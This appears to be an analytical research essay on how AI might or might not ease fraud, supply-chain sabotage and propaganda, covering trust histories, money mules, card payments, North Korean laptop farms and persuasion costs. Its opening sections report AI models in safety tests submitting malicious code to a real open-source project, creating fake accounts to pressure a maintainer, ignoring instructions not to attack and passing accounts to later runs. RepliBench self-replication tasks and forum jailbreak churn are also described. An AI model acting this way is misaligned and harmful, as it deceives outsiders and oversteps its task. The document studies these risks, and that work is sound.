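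In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A member of the public warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of harm.

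The incident is strong evidence that the model was willing to deceive people. Nobody had told it to, although in some runs a faulty prompt had led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with a simulated internet in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a follow-up published in October. They edited the model's working notes to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

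Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six exceeded 8%. When Mythos 5 did not attack, its written reasoning was mostly about practical barriers, such as difficulty in getting an account. For most of the newer models, it was mainly about an attack being harmful or outside the task. External obstacles therefore seem to have prevented many attacks by Mythos 5, and it would probably attack more often if they weakened. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so it is uncertain how they would behave without that suspicion.

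There is much less evidence about ability. Mythos 5 could write code, open accounts and argue its case, but it had no track record that would give the maintainer reason to believe it. In the xz case, the unknown accounts that complained were backing someone whose patches Collin had already been accepting, whereas in July 2026 the contributor and its supporters were all strangers. A single refusal doesn't show how often this approach would fail with other maintainers, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

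*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AISI study, reports that the model sometimes made harmless contributions before a malicious one, a small step towards building a record. In many runs, the model failed to create an account and never got that far. The result shows that a model may choose to earn trust before abusing it. But each run was limited to 200 turns and another AI system played the maintainer, so the study does not show that a model could keep this up with real people for months. GPT-6 Astra also often concluded that its surroundings were simulated, which may have changed its behaviour.

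A false identity with years of history would have to outlast any single run of an AI agent. In the July incident, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Those accounts were at most a few days old, but the handover shows that a false identity can outlast the run that created it.

### How open-source projects have responded

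Maintainers now have less reason to treat a useful patch as a sign of commitment. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026) writes that the effort of contributing used to be "a natural gating mechanism". In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of proposed changes to one long-running project involve AI, and writes that the AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. Better fixes help the software, but Jia Tan earned a maintainer's trust by submitting good patches.

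Most public complaints concern bad patches. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined proposed changes that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted them and typically closed them within three days. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases. The study covered only submissions that maintainers had recognised as AI output and disliked, so it can't show how many competent AI patches were accepted unnoticed. The decline after May could reflect better patches, stricter rules or maintainers no longer applying the label.

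Projects have responded in several ways:

| Who | Change |
|---|---|
| curl, a widely used tool for transferring data | Ended its payments for reports of security flaws |
| GitHub | Lets a project accept proposed changes only from people it has already added as collaborators |
| Apache DataFusion | Limits open proposals, after some people submitted ten or more in a day |
| Flue and tldraw | Refuse outside code changes, and prefer to have the maintainers' own AI agents write them |

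Chiang describes the first two. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) explains the DataFusion limit, and *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports the refusals. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the trend extends to Rust and Godot.

Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust, because the harmful releases in the xz and Shai-Hulud cases came from accounts that people already trusted. In Chiang's view, projects lack both the capacity to review code and careful control over who can do what. Chiang is right about attackers who already have trusted access, but the limits may do more to stop a future Jia Tan than Chiang suggests, because nobody can earn a maintainer's trust by submitting patches to a project that accepts none from outsiders.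 The limits also keep honest newcomers from earning trust this way, and a project whose only maintainer quits will still need a successor.

Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, used to give priority to new contributors and now plans to concentrate on people who use the software. In signalling theory, this replaces a signal that has become easy to produce (a working patch) with one that should be harder to fake (a real need for the patch). An AI system can make up a story about needing the patch, but running a real service on the software for a year costs money.

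### Many slow histories at once

AI cannot backdate a history that other people keep. A fraudster who starts today and needs a two-year record must wait two years, however good the model is. But AI may let one person maintain many records at once, though each would still take two years.

Suppose a person working alone can maintain three false identities at a time, each of which takes two years to mature. By Little's law, that person finishes 1.5 identities a year on average. If AI raises the number maintained to 300, the average rises to 150 a year. If each identity also has a 3% chance of exposure in any month, about 48% will last two years, which leaves roughly 72 usable identities a year with AI, compared with fewer than one without it.

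That calculation assumes that exposing one identity doesn't help expose the others. Three hundred identities run by the same AI system might write alike, be active at the same hours or share payment details, and a lender or platform that spots the pattern could remove them all at once. Defenders therefore gain more from comparing accounts than from examining each one more closely. A large bank or GitHub can do this much better than a maintainer who sees only one project.

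Identity checks and a shortage of suitable targets also limit how many trusted false identities an attacker can build. Very few open-source projects are both important and short of a maintainer, and each invented borrower has to pass a bank's identity check before a credit history can begin. An attacker could more plausibly build large numbers of accounts of the kind that anyone can open and that gain trust automatically with age and activity.

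The delay also affects how soon anyone would notice such an attempt. By de Icaza's account, AI patches have become roughly correct only in the past year. If someone began using them to build a false reputation in late 2025 and took as long as Jia Tan did, the sabotage would come in early 2028. Until then, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody is trying.

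## Identity records, payment channels and the people who provide them

An *institutional record* is an entry that others rely on because of who keeps it, such as a name in a passport office's files or a balance in a bank's ledger. A *gatekeeper* is an institution or person that must agree to a step before it can happen, such as a bank, an employer or a supplier. Neither needs a long history. A passport issued this morning works as well at a border as one issued eight years ago, because border officers trust the government that issued it.

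A *know-your-customer check* is the identity check that a bank or other firm makes before it opens an account or provides a service. Some checks only compare a document with a face, while others also confirm the details with whoever issued the document. Better image generation threatens the first kind much more than the second, because AI can produce a picture of a passport but can't add an entry to the passport office's files.

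Criminals can also use the records of real people, with or without those people's knowledge. In several of the best-documented schemes, the scarce input was a person with a real bank account or home address.

### Why stolen bank passwords were cheap

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley argued around 2011 that thieves had far more stolen bank passwords than they could use. They started from a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, though most banks refund everything.

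Banks promise to refund customers who report a theft. Florêncio and Herley infer from this that banks can usually reverse a transfer made with only a password, or find out who was behind it. If a password were enough to move money irreversibly and without a trace of who received it, any customer could send money to an account she secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not then afford to promise refunds.

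A thief therefore needs a *money mule*, a person whose real account receives the stolen money and who sends it on in a way that the bank can't reverse. Many mules think they have found an ordinary job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps a tenth as commission:

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
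| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect stolen from the mule. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank bears the loss.

Mules were much scarcer than passwords. Researchers found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days on one network of infected computers, or about 300,000 a year at that rate. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer. Using all the passwords from that one network would therefore have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco estimated that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1. When mules are that scarce, a thief gains little from stealing more passwords, except a wider choice of victims.

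Florêncio and Herley also point to prices. In one case, sellers asked $500 for access to accounts that supposedly held $10 million. If a password were all it took to empty an account, nobody would sell one so cheaply. This is weaker evidence than the shortage of mules. Florêncio and Herley themselves note that the figures are asking prices and that they knew of no published account of a completed sale. Buyers would also pay little for passwords that were probably fake, even if emptying an account were easy.

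The refund rule doesn't cover businesses, but banks often recovered stolen money for them too. In five thefts from organisations that Krebs documented, banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of the $5.0 million taken. These five publicised cases may not be typical.

AI could ease the shortage of mules, because recruiting them depends largely on persuasion and an AI system can hold many conversations at once. But every mule still needs a real account, which becomes useless to the thief once the bank freezes it. A thief who wanted to make 100 times as many transfers would have to recruit new mules about 100 times as fast.

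### Three banks and a billion links

People who sell counterfeit goods online need a bank that will accept card payments for them, because their customers want to pay by card. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), followed this trade from the spam email to the delivered parcel. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and identified the sales programmes behind sites offering medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then attempted 120 orders, of which 76 reached the stage at which a bank authorises the payment and 56 went through completely.

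The 76 authorised orders led to 13 banks. Three, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That percentage is a share of spam, because Levchenko and colleagues weighted each programme by how heavily spammers advertised it. Some accounts misreport it as a share of sales, which the study did not measure. The researchers also assumed that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, as nearly all the test purchases suggested.

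Other parts of the business were concentrated too, but sellers could replace them easily:

| What the seller needed | Concentration | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | One company had registered almost 40% of them | Often under $1 each in bulk |
| Computers to host the sites | 100 internet addresses served the sites behind over 80% of the spam | Thousands of hosting companies, available on demand |
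| A bank to take card payments | Three banks covered over 95% | Days or weeks of applications and checks |

The banks were a bottleneck because the trade relied on a small number of them and they were hard to replace. Few banks would knowingly take such customers, and each new arrangement took time. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months, and only one new bank appeared, although many sellers switched banks in that period. Hosting was also concentrated, but shutting down the 100 hosting addresses would have interrupted most of the trade only briefly.

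They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks involved. A few test purchases would identify a seller's new bank faster than the seller could find another. Defenders against computer crime rarely have that advantage, because an attacker can usually replace a blocked address within minutes.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

From November 2011, owners of well-known brands tried something similar. They bought counterfeit goods, identified the account that took the money and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank that held the account. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results in *Priceless*. Over two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 sales programmes, and 429 of the orders succeeded.

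In almost every case, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues then looked at what happened to the next order from the same programme, and compared this with accounts that had gone out of use without any known complaint:

| Next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No known complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank, different account | 10% | 36% |
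| Different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. But the share of programmes from which nobody could buy again was almost the same in both columns, so for most sellers a complaint meant an expensive change of bank rather than the end of the business. Banks that accept risky merchants hold back part of those merchants' income as security, and a seller who lost an account could lose more than $1 million with it.

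The overall figures combine two trades with different results. For pirated software, orders stopped succeeding after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of 44 cases without one. For medicines, they stopped after 4 of 32 complaints and in 26 of 141 cases without one, so there is no sign that complaints put pharmacies out of business. The numbers are small, and some sellers may have refused the researchers' orders because they suspected a test.

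Other evidence supports the difference, however. One software manufacturer had pursued every programme selling its products, and then each new account those programmes opened. One programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. After 8 of the 16 complaints about software sellers, the next order went through at a different bank, so a forum member who wrote that all the software programmes had closed was exaggerating. The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough, but they suffered too. One of their advertisers wrote, "Visa is burning us with napalm."

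How much the payment bottleneck hurt the trade thus depended on how persistently somebody enforced it. Spending weeks replacing a bank account is a serious obstacle if the new account lasts a month, but a minor one if it lasts three years. Enforcement also created business for intermediaries. In a talk listed by USENIX (2016), McCoy described card-processing services that specialised in counterfeit sellers and had become essential to those sellers' profits.

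### Payment without a bank

Some of the software sellers who lost their card accounts tried Bitcoin, apparently without success. McCoy and colleagues explain that an alternative payment method works only if customers know how to use it, want the product badly enough and can't easily buy from a rival who takes cards. In 2012, someone looking for cheap software had little reason to learn about Bitcoin.

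Victims of extortion have a strong reason to work out an unfamiliar form of payment, because an organisation whose files have been stolen can't go elsewhere as a customer could. The criminal who used Claude against at least 17 organisations in 2025 demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin from each. Cryptocurrency lets the criminal receive money without a bank's consent, and no bank can reverse the payment afterwards.

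This removes the gatekeeper from only one step. The victim usually has to buy the cryptocurrency first, and the criminal may later want ordinary money. Exchanges that convert one into the other often make their own know-your-customer checks. The spam studies are therefore a poor guide to how much payment channels constrain extortion today, though they may still apply to goods that people buy by card.

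### North Koreans in American jobs

North Koreans get well-paid remote jobs across the technology industry by posing as people living in the United States or elsewhere, and their earnings help fund North Korea's weapons programmes. These workers used to train for years at elite universities. Anthropic (2025) writes in its August report that this training "likely created a bottleneck", because the government could place only as many workers as it could train. According to the company, Claude and other models have "effectively removed this constraint".

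Anthropic's evidence is the workers' use of Claude. About 80% of that use was consistent with the workers already having jobs, and most of the rest seems to have been interview preparation. The workers appeared unable to write basic code, fix errors or compose a professional email without help, but according to public reporting they kept jobs at Fortune 500 companies. This is good evidence that some people can now do the work without the training. It doesn't show how many trained workers had used AI less or not at all, or whether the total number of North Koreans in such jobs had grown.

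American court cases show that the scheme also required helpers in the United States. Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm, a place where a helper keeps the computers that employers send to their supposed American staff, at her home in Arizona. A photograph in The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* shows the machines with notes of the company and identity that went with each. Two other Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, ran similar farms. The figures for Chapman come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) and the prosecutors' account in Fortune (2025), and those for the Wangs come from the Justice Department.

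| | Chapman | Wang and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen identities | 68 | At least 80 |
| Employers deceived | 309 American companies and 2 multinationals | More than 100 American companies |
| Illicit revenue | More than $17 million | More than $5 million |
| Prison sentence | 102 months | 108 months for Kejia Wang |

The identities belonged to real people, unlike the synthetic identities that fraudsters use to build up credit. Prosecutors said that the workers' earnings created false tax debts in the victims' names, and that one victim could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using the same Social Security number.

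A better AI system can't provide a genuine Social Security record or a house in Arizona. According to an official statement quoted by Michigan Public (2025), even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". Prosecutors have an interest in stressing the importance of the person they have just convicted, but all the documented operations did depend on such help.

A requirement is not necessarily a bottleneck, though. Chapman alone served more than 300 employers, and at that rate 30 helpers could support more than 9,000 jobs. Each stolen identity in the case was used with between four and five employers on average. Helpers also seem to have been cheap. Chapman charged the workers $176,850 (Fortune, 2025), or about 1% of the revenue. If helpers had been the scarcest input, they might have charged more, although Chapman claimed not to know that a sanctioned country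 was involved and may not have realised what the service was worth.

Relying on a few helpers makes the scheme vulnerable. A single arrest can expose hundreds of false employees, and in June 2025 the authorities announced raids on 29 other laptop farms. If police keep finding these farms, a shortage of helpers could limit the scheme as training once did. Employers can also block some of the hires. Workers in the Chapman scheme failed to get jobs at two government agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service. This may reflect stricter vetting of government staff, but two failures are weak evidence.

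### The identity check in RepliBench

The North Korean workers are people who use AI, but an AI system acting on its own would also need records and consent. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested whether models could get them. The benchmark breaks down what a model would have to do to copy itself across the internet without human help: obtain its own *weights* (the numbers that make up the model), set itself up on other computers, get money or computing power, and avoid being shut down. The institute tested seven models on 20 families of tasks, mostly using simulated versions of outside services.

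The best model passed 15 of the 20 families, and 9 of the 20 in their hardest form. "Passed" has a generous meaning here, namely a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, this requires

$$1-(1-p)^{10} > 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \quad p > 0.067$$

A model that fails 93 times in 100 can therefore pass. This standard is sensible when failure has no consequences, as in configuring a rented computer. It is less suitable when a task needs someone's approval, because a bank that has rejected nine suspicious applications may examine the tenth more closely.

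Even by this standard, every model failed the know-your-customer task, which required getting an invented person through a simple simulated check. The models handled cryptocurrency well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. The institute concluded that the models would face "significant barriers" in traditional finance without human helpers.

The models failed largely because they produced crude pictures. The institute expected much better results soon, because better image generators had come out after the tests. RepliBench therefore measured an obstacle that was mostly informational and likely to shrink. A model that produced a perfect picture would still have no entry in the issuing office's files, and a simulated check of pictures can't show how often real banks would notice the missing entry.

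In the institute's 2026 work on supply-chain attacks, Claude Mythos 5 opened fake accounts and GPT-6 Astra often failed to. These were ordinary code-sharing accounts, which require much less proof of identity than a bank account, so the results are only weak evidence about financial checks.

### Who gained on the criminal forums

If records, payments and helpers limit much of cybercrime, better coding tools should have changed it less than many people feared. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, tested this using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms, and read about 3,200 of them closely. The study first appeared in March 2026, and a revised version adds discussions up to July.

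People who could already program gained the most from AI coding tools, mainly by saving time on routine work. AI also helped people who ran high-volume schemes with small profits, such as websites filled with text to attract advertising money, networks of fake social media accounts and some romance scams. These schemes had relied on automation for years, and AI made the automated material more varied and harder to recognise.

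Novices gained little from AI. Most used ready-made scripts, which they often found more useful, so being unable to write code had not been holding them back. Hughes and colleagues argue that success in this kind of crime depends more on administration, managing customers and *cashing out* (turning the proceeds into usable money). They found nobody on the forums selling AI services for cashing out.

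In 2026 the forums, like the software industry, took up AI coding on a large scale. One pattern in the new discussions was that people announced a finished project that AI had helped them program, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

AI companies can also act as gatekeepers. From late 2024, forum members complained that methods for defeating the safeguards on mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week. Determined users still got through, but Hughes and colleagues conclude that the added effort made it difficult to build a large operation on such methods. Forum members could avoid this problem by running downloadable models themselves, but they found those models slower and less capable.

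The study covers forums that anyone can join. Professional groups may use AI very differently and have no reason to discuss it there. Hughes and colleagues reply that valuable new tools would normally have turned up for sale on the forums by now, which is plausible only for tools that criminals would rather sell than keep to themselves.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is much more alarming. It reports that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. In one case, criminals stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

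The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it found and describes them as untypical, while Hughes and colleagues studied ordinary forum members. The crimes also differ. The thieves in Anthropic's cases wanted company data, which they could copy without a mule or a merchant account. They needed a payment channel only when they tried to sell the data or extort the owner, so the limits Florêncio and Herley found for bank passwords apply to them later and perhaps more weakly.

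Those limits don't apply to some attackers. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group with apparent links to Russian state espionage used AI at every stage of an operation to steal emails and documents from governments and drone manufacturers. It wanted the information itself, so it had no proceeds to cash out. Florêncio and Herley noted that getting away with money is much harder than causing damage, and suggested that the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for profit might therefore be good news.

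## Reaching an audience

Propaganda has no effect until somebody sees it. AI can write an article or a thousand social media posts for almost nothing, but the time people have for reading and watching barely grows. Attention is a non-informational bottleneck because it has to come from other people.

For a political message to have an effect, somebody has to produce it, people have to see it, some of them have to engage with it (by replying or watching to the end, for example), and some of those have to change what they think or do. AI has made production very cheap. Most research on AI persuasion measures only the change in opinion, among people whom the researchers have recruited and paid for their attention.

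### Persuading people who have agreed to listen

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both persuasion and the cost of finding people to persuade in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first recruited 5,198 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group watched an unrelated video. A second watched a teacher argue for three minutes that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The rest discussed the question with a chatbot that took the teacher's side.

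The video and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. Whether the chatbot presented itself as an AI or as a human made no difference. A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three political issues, replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot was still no more persuasive than they were.

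Researchers call this method *forced exposure*. Participants can't skip the video or ignore the chatbot, so the method measures how persuasive a message is once it has someone's attention, but not how many people would pay attention to it if they had the choice.

Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 in experiments with 19,145 people. On the immigration question, chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video tested in the earlier study. These experiments also used forced exposure. They measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they don't show how much of the larger effect would last.

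### The price of a conversation

To find out what it costs to get people talking, Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI. One version offered $1 for taking part:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 8,253 |
| Wrote at least one message to the chatbot | 102 |
| Wrote at least two messages | 73 |
| Would have a changed opinion five weeks later, if the survey result held | About 4 |

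Even with the payment, only 0.9% of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement had a conversation of two or more messages with the chatbot. Assuming that 5% of those who talk to it change their opinion, this gives about 4 changed opinions, compared with about 413 if everyone had talked to it. This is the main reason the researchers conclude that exposure limits chatbots more than persuasiveness does.

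They then estimated the cost of each lasting change of opinion:

$$\text{cost per changed opinion} = \frac{\text{cost per person reached}}{\text{share of those people who change}}$$

| Method | Cost per viewer or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per changed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
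| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The paper calls the last column the cost per vote, but the experiments measured support for policies, not how people voted. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the final version appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* and gives a range of $48 to $75.

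Running the AI cost only about five cents per conversation. If the AI were free, the $74 in the table would fall to $73. A chatbot one and a half times as persuasive, roughly the advantage the 2025 models had over the immigration video, would lower it to about $49. Better AI can therefore make persuasion cheaper, mainly by changing more minds per conversation.

The comparison with human persuasion is much less secure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, where viewers may look away, while a chatbot would keep all of its own. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of the video method from $100 to about $7. If the video kept more than about 2% of its effect, it would be cheaper than every chatbot method in the table.

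There is some reason to treat the two differently, because a person who chooses to type replies is probably paying attention. But the researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage in the transcripts than the survey participants did. The estimates therefore don't establish that AI persuasion is cheaper.

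The claim that chatbots are hard to scale also needs a qualification. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that reached all of them would change about 5,500 opinions. Meta has far more users. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that showing their advertisement to 130 million Americans on Meta would change 57,000 opinions, or about 4 for every 10,000 people shown it. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and change 21,000 opinions, or 5 for every 10,000 people shown the video. On these assumptions, the two methods change opinions at similar rates, and both need a very large audience to change many.

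*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a December 2025 essay, generalizes the argument. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Research on larger models fits this pattern. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe a study of nearly 77,000 people in which each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect.

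The content of a message also affects how many people see it, because people share some messages more than others. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research released up to October 2025, describes work in which researchers used data from the Brexit referendum to train models to write posts that would attract engagement in polarised communities. If AI gets good at this, it could attract some of the attention that a campaign would otherwise have to buy.

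People may also be less willing to engage when they know that an AI is contacting them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of penalties for using AI in the United States and Britain, asked people to imagine a human campaigner or a chatbot contacting them for a campaign they disagreed with. Their answers are weak evidence of how people respond to real messages. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) addresses the last of the four steps and reports effects on action as well as opinion, but an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them to act. No field experiment published in 2026 appears to follow people from first seeing an AI campaign to what they later do.

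### Borrowed newspapers and borrowed authority

Covert propagandists also struggle to reach an audience. In 2024 OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that AI helped them write more and translate better, but that without credible distribution "you're going to struggle getting it across", according to LAist. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that were more successful at finding an audience.

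OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity on one platform that spreads no further) to 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings for the October cases. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* gives the rating for the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community". A separate group of Russian accounts promoted the institute. The Chinese case comes from another OpenAI report.

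| Campaign | How it sought an audience | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, in Latin America | Forged material, news coverage and a front research centre | Official denials and a reaction from a European politician | 5 |
| Iranian, articles | Fake journalists who pitched to real publications | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian, Burke Institute | A website with expert profiles, promoted on social media | Few views for typical posts | Low 3 |
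| Iranian, comments | Batches of social media comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Chinese, against OpenAI | Posts on X | Little or no engagement for most posts | 1 |

The two Iranian rows are the most useful to compare because the same operators used the same AI tools for both. Their comments drew little attention, while their articles appeared in publications that already had readers. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Only some of those followers would have seen any given article, so the figure is an upper limit on that audience.

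Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the articles' language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian campaign would have found much harder a few years ago. Whether editors accepted an article had depended partly on fluent English, which AI could supply. Some outlets also had lower barriers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one fake author posted in a section of the Daily Kos website where anyone can publish without review.

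It is less clear how the Russian operation reached its audience. The operators ran the Social Research Center and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These employees seem to have written much of the center's published material, but the claims known to have spread came mostly from elsewhere. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that a few of their inventions travelled so far that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted them.

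The campaign's best-documented success began with an email. The operators said that in May 2026 they impersonated an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The message drew its credibility from the education authority's name and reached an audience through the two outlets and the politician. The research centre seems to have played no part in this.

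The Burke Institute is further evidence that a front organisation doesn't bring an audience by itself. It had an address, expert profiles and copied academic work, yet its official accounts had few followers. The more successful campaigns got much of their reach from institutions and people, mostly existing institutions that the operators deceived.

OpenAI says that among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Part of this pattern may come from the rating scale, if a story in an established outlet itself raises the rating. The ratings also measure how far a claim spread, not whether anyone believed it. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

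### Paying to be seen

A lawful campaign with enough money can buy exposure. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 promoting such ads that year.

The money paid for showing the advertisements to people as well as making them. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with spending averaging roughly $490,000 per advertisement. Campaign practitioners told Chen, Kalla and colleagues that 1,000 views cost $50. At that price, $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion views, or 14 for every American adult. Actual prices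 vary widely, so this is only a rough estimate.

These figures show that cheap production didn't remove the cost of distribution. They don't show how many votes changed or that AI increased anybody's exposure, since the campaigns might have spent the same money on conventional advertisements. Foreign propagandists may have the money for distribution but be unable to spend it without revealing who they are. Campaigns often didn't disclose their use of AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one analysis carried no such notice.

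### Assistants that already have an audience

All of this assumes that the persuader has to find people, but AI assistants have more than a billion users, who start the conversations themselves. If one in 1,000 of a billion users discussed a disputed policy with an assistant in a given week, that would produce a million conversations without any advertising. Chen, Kalla and colleagues would expect only slightly more from showing their advertisement to half of American adults.

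Attention may therefore not be a bottleneck for a company that runs a popular assistant. Anyone else would first have to gain influence over the assistant, so their bottleneck would be the security of the company's systems and the honesty of its staff. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors who took control of such systems could run persuasion campaigns quickly and on a large scale.

Two parts of this argument have good evidence: assistants have a large audience, and chatbots have changed people's opinions in experiments. The experiments do not show how much a slanted assistant would change opinions in ordinary use. People mostly ask assistants about other things, and they may stop using one they find biased. However, users' trust in a familiar assistant could make the effect larger than in a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

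### Personas that try to build one

A propagandist without an assistant could instead create AI personas, invented characters that post for months and gather followers. AI makes it easy to keep many personas active, but each must still attract real followers, which takes time.

The documented attempts have had modest results. OpenAI tracked a network that used an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok, where each channel had about 1,900 followers. The YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views and the most popular TikTok video reached 63,300, but OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared the YouTube videos or that news media had cited them. The network's main account on X drew far less attention, with 172 followers and never more than four reposts.

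In another network, one account had 17,000 followers. It was created in 2014, posted for three days and then went silent for almost ten years. OpenAI considered this pattern typical of accounts that have been taken over, and advised caution about the follower count. The operators had probably acquired those followers, real or not, along with the account.

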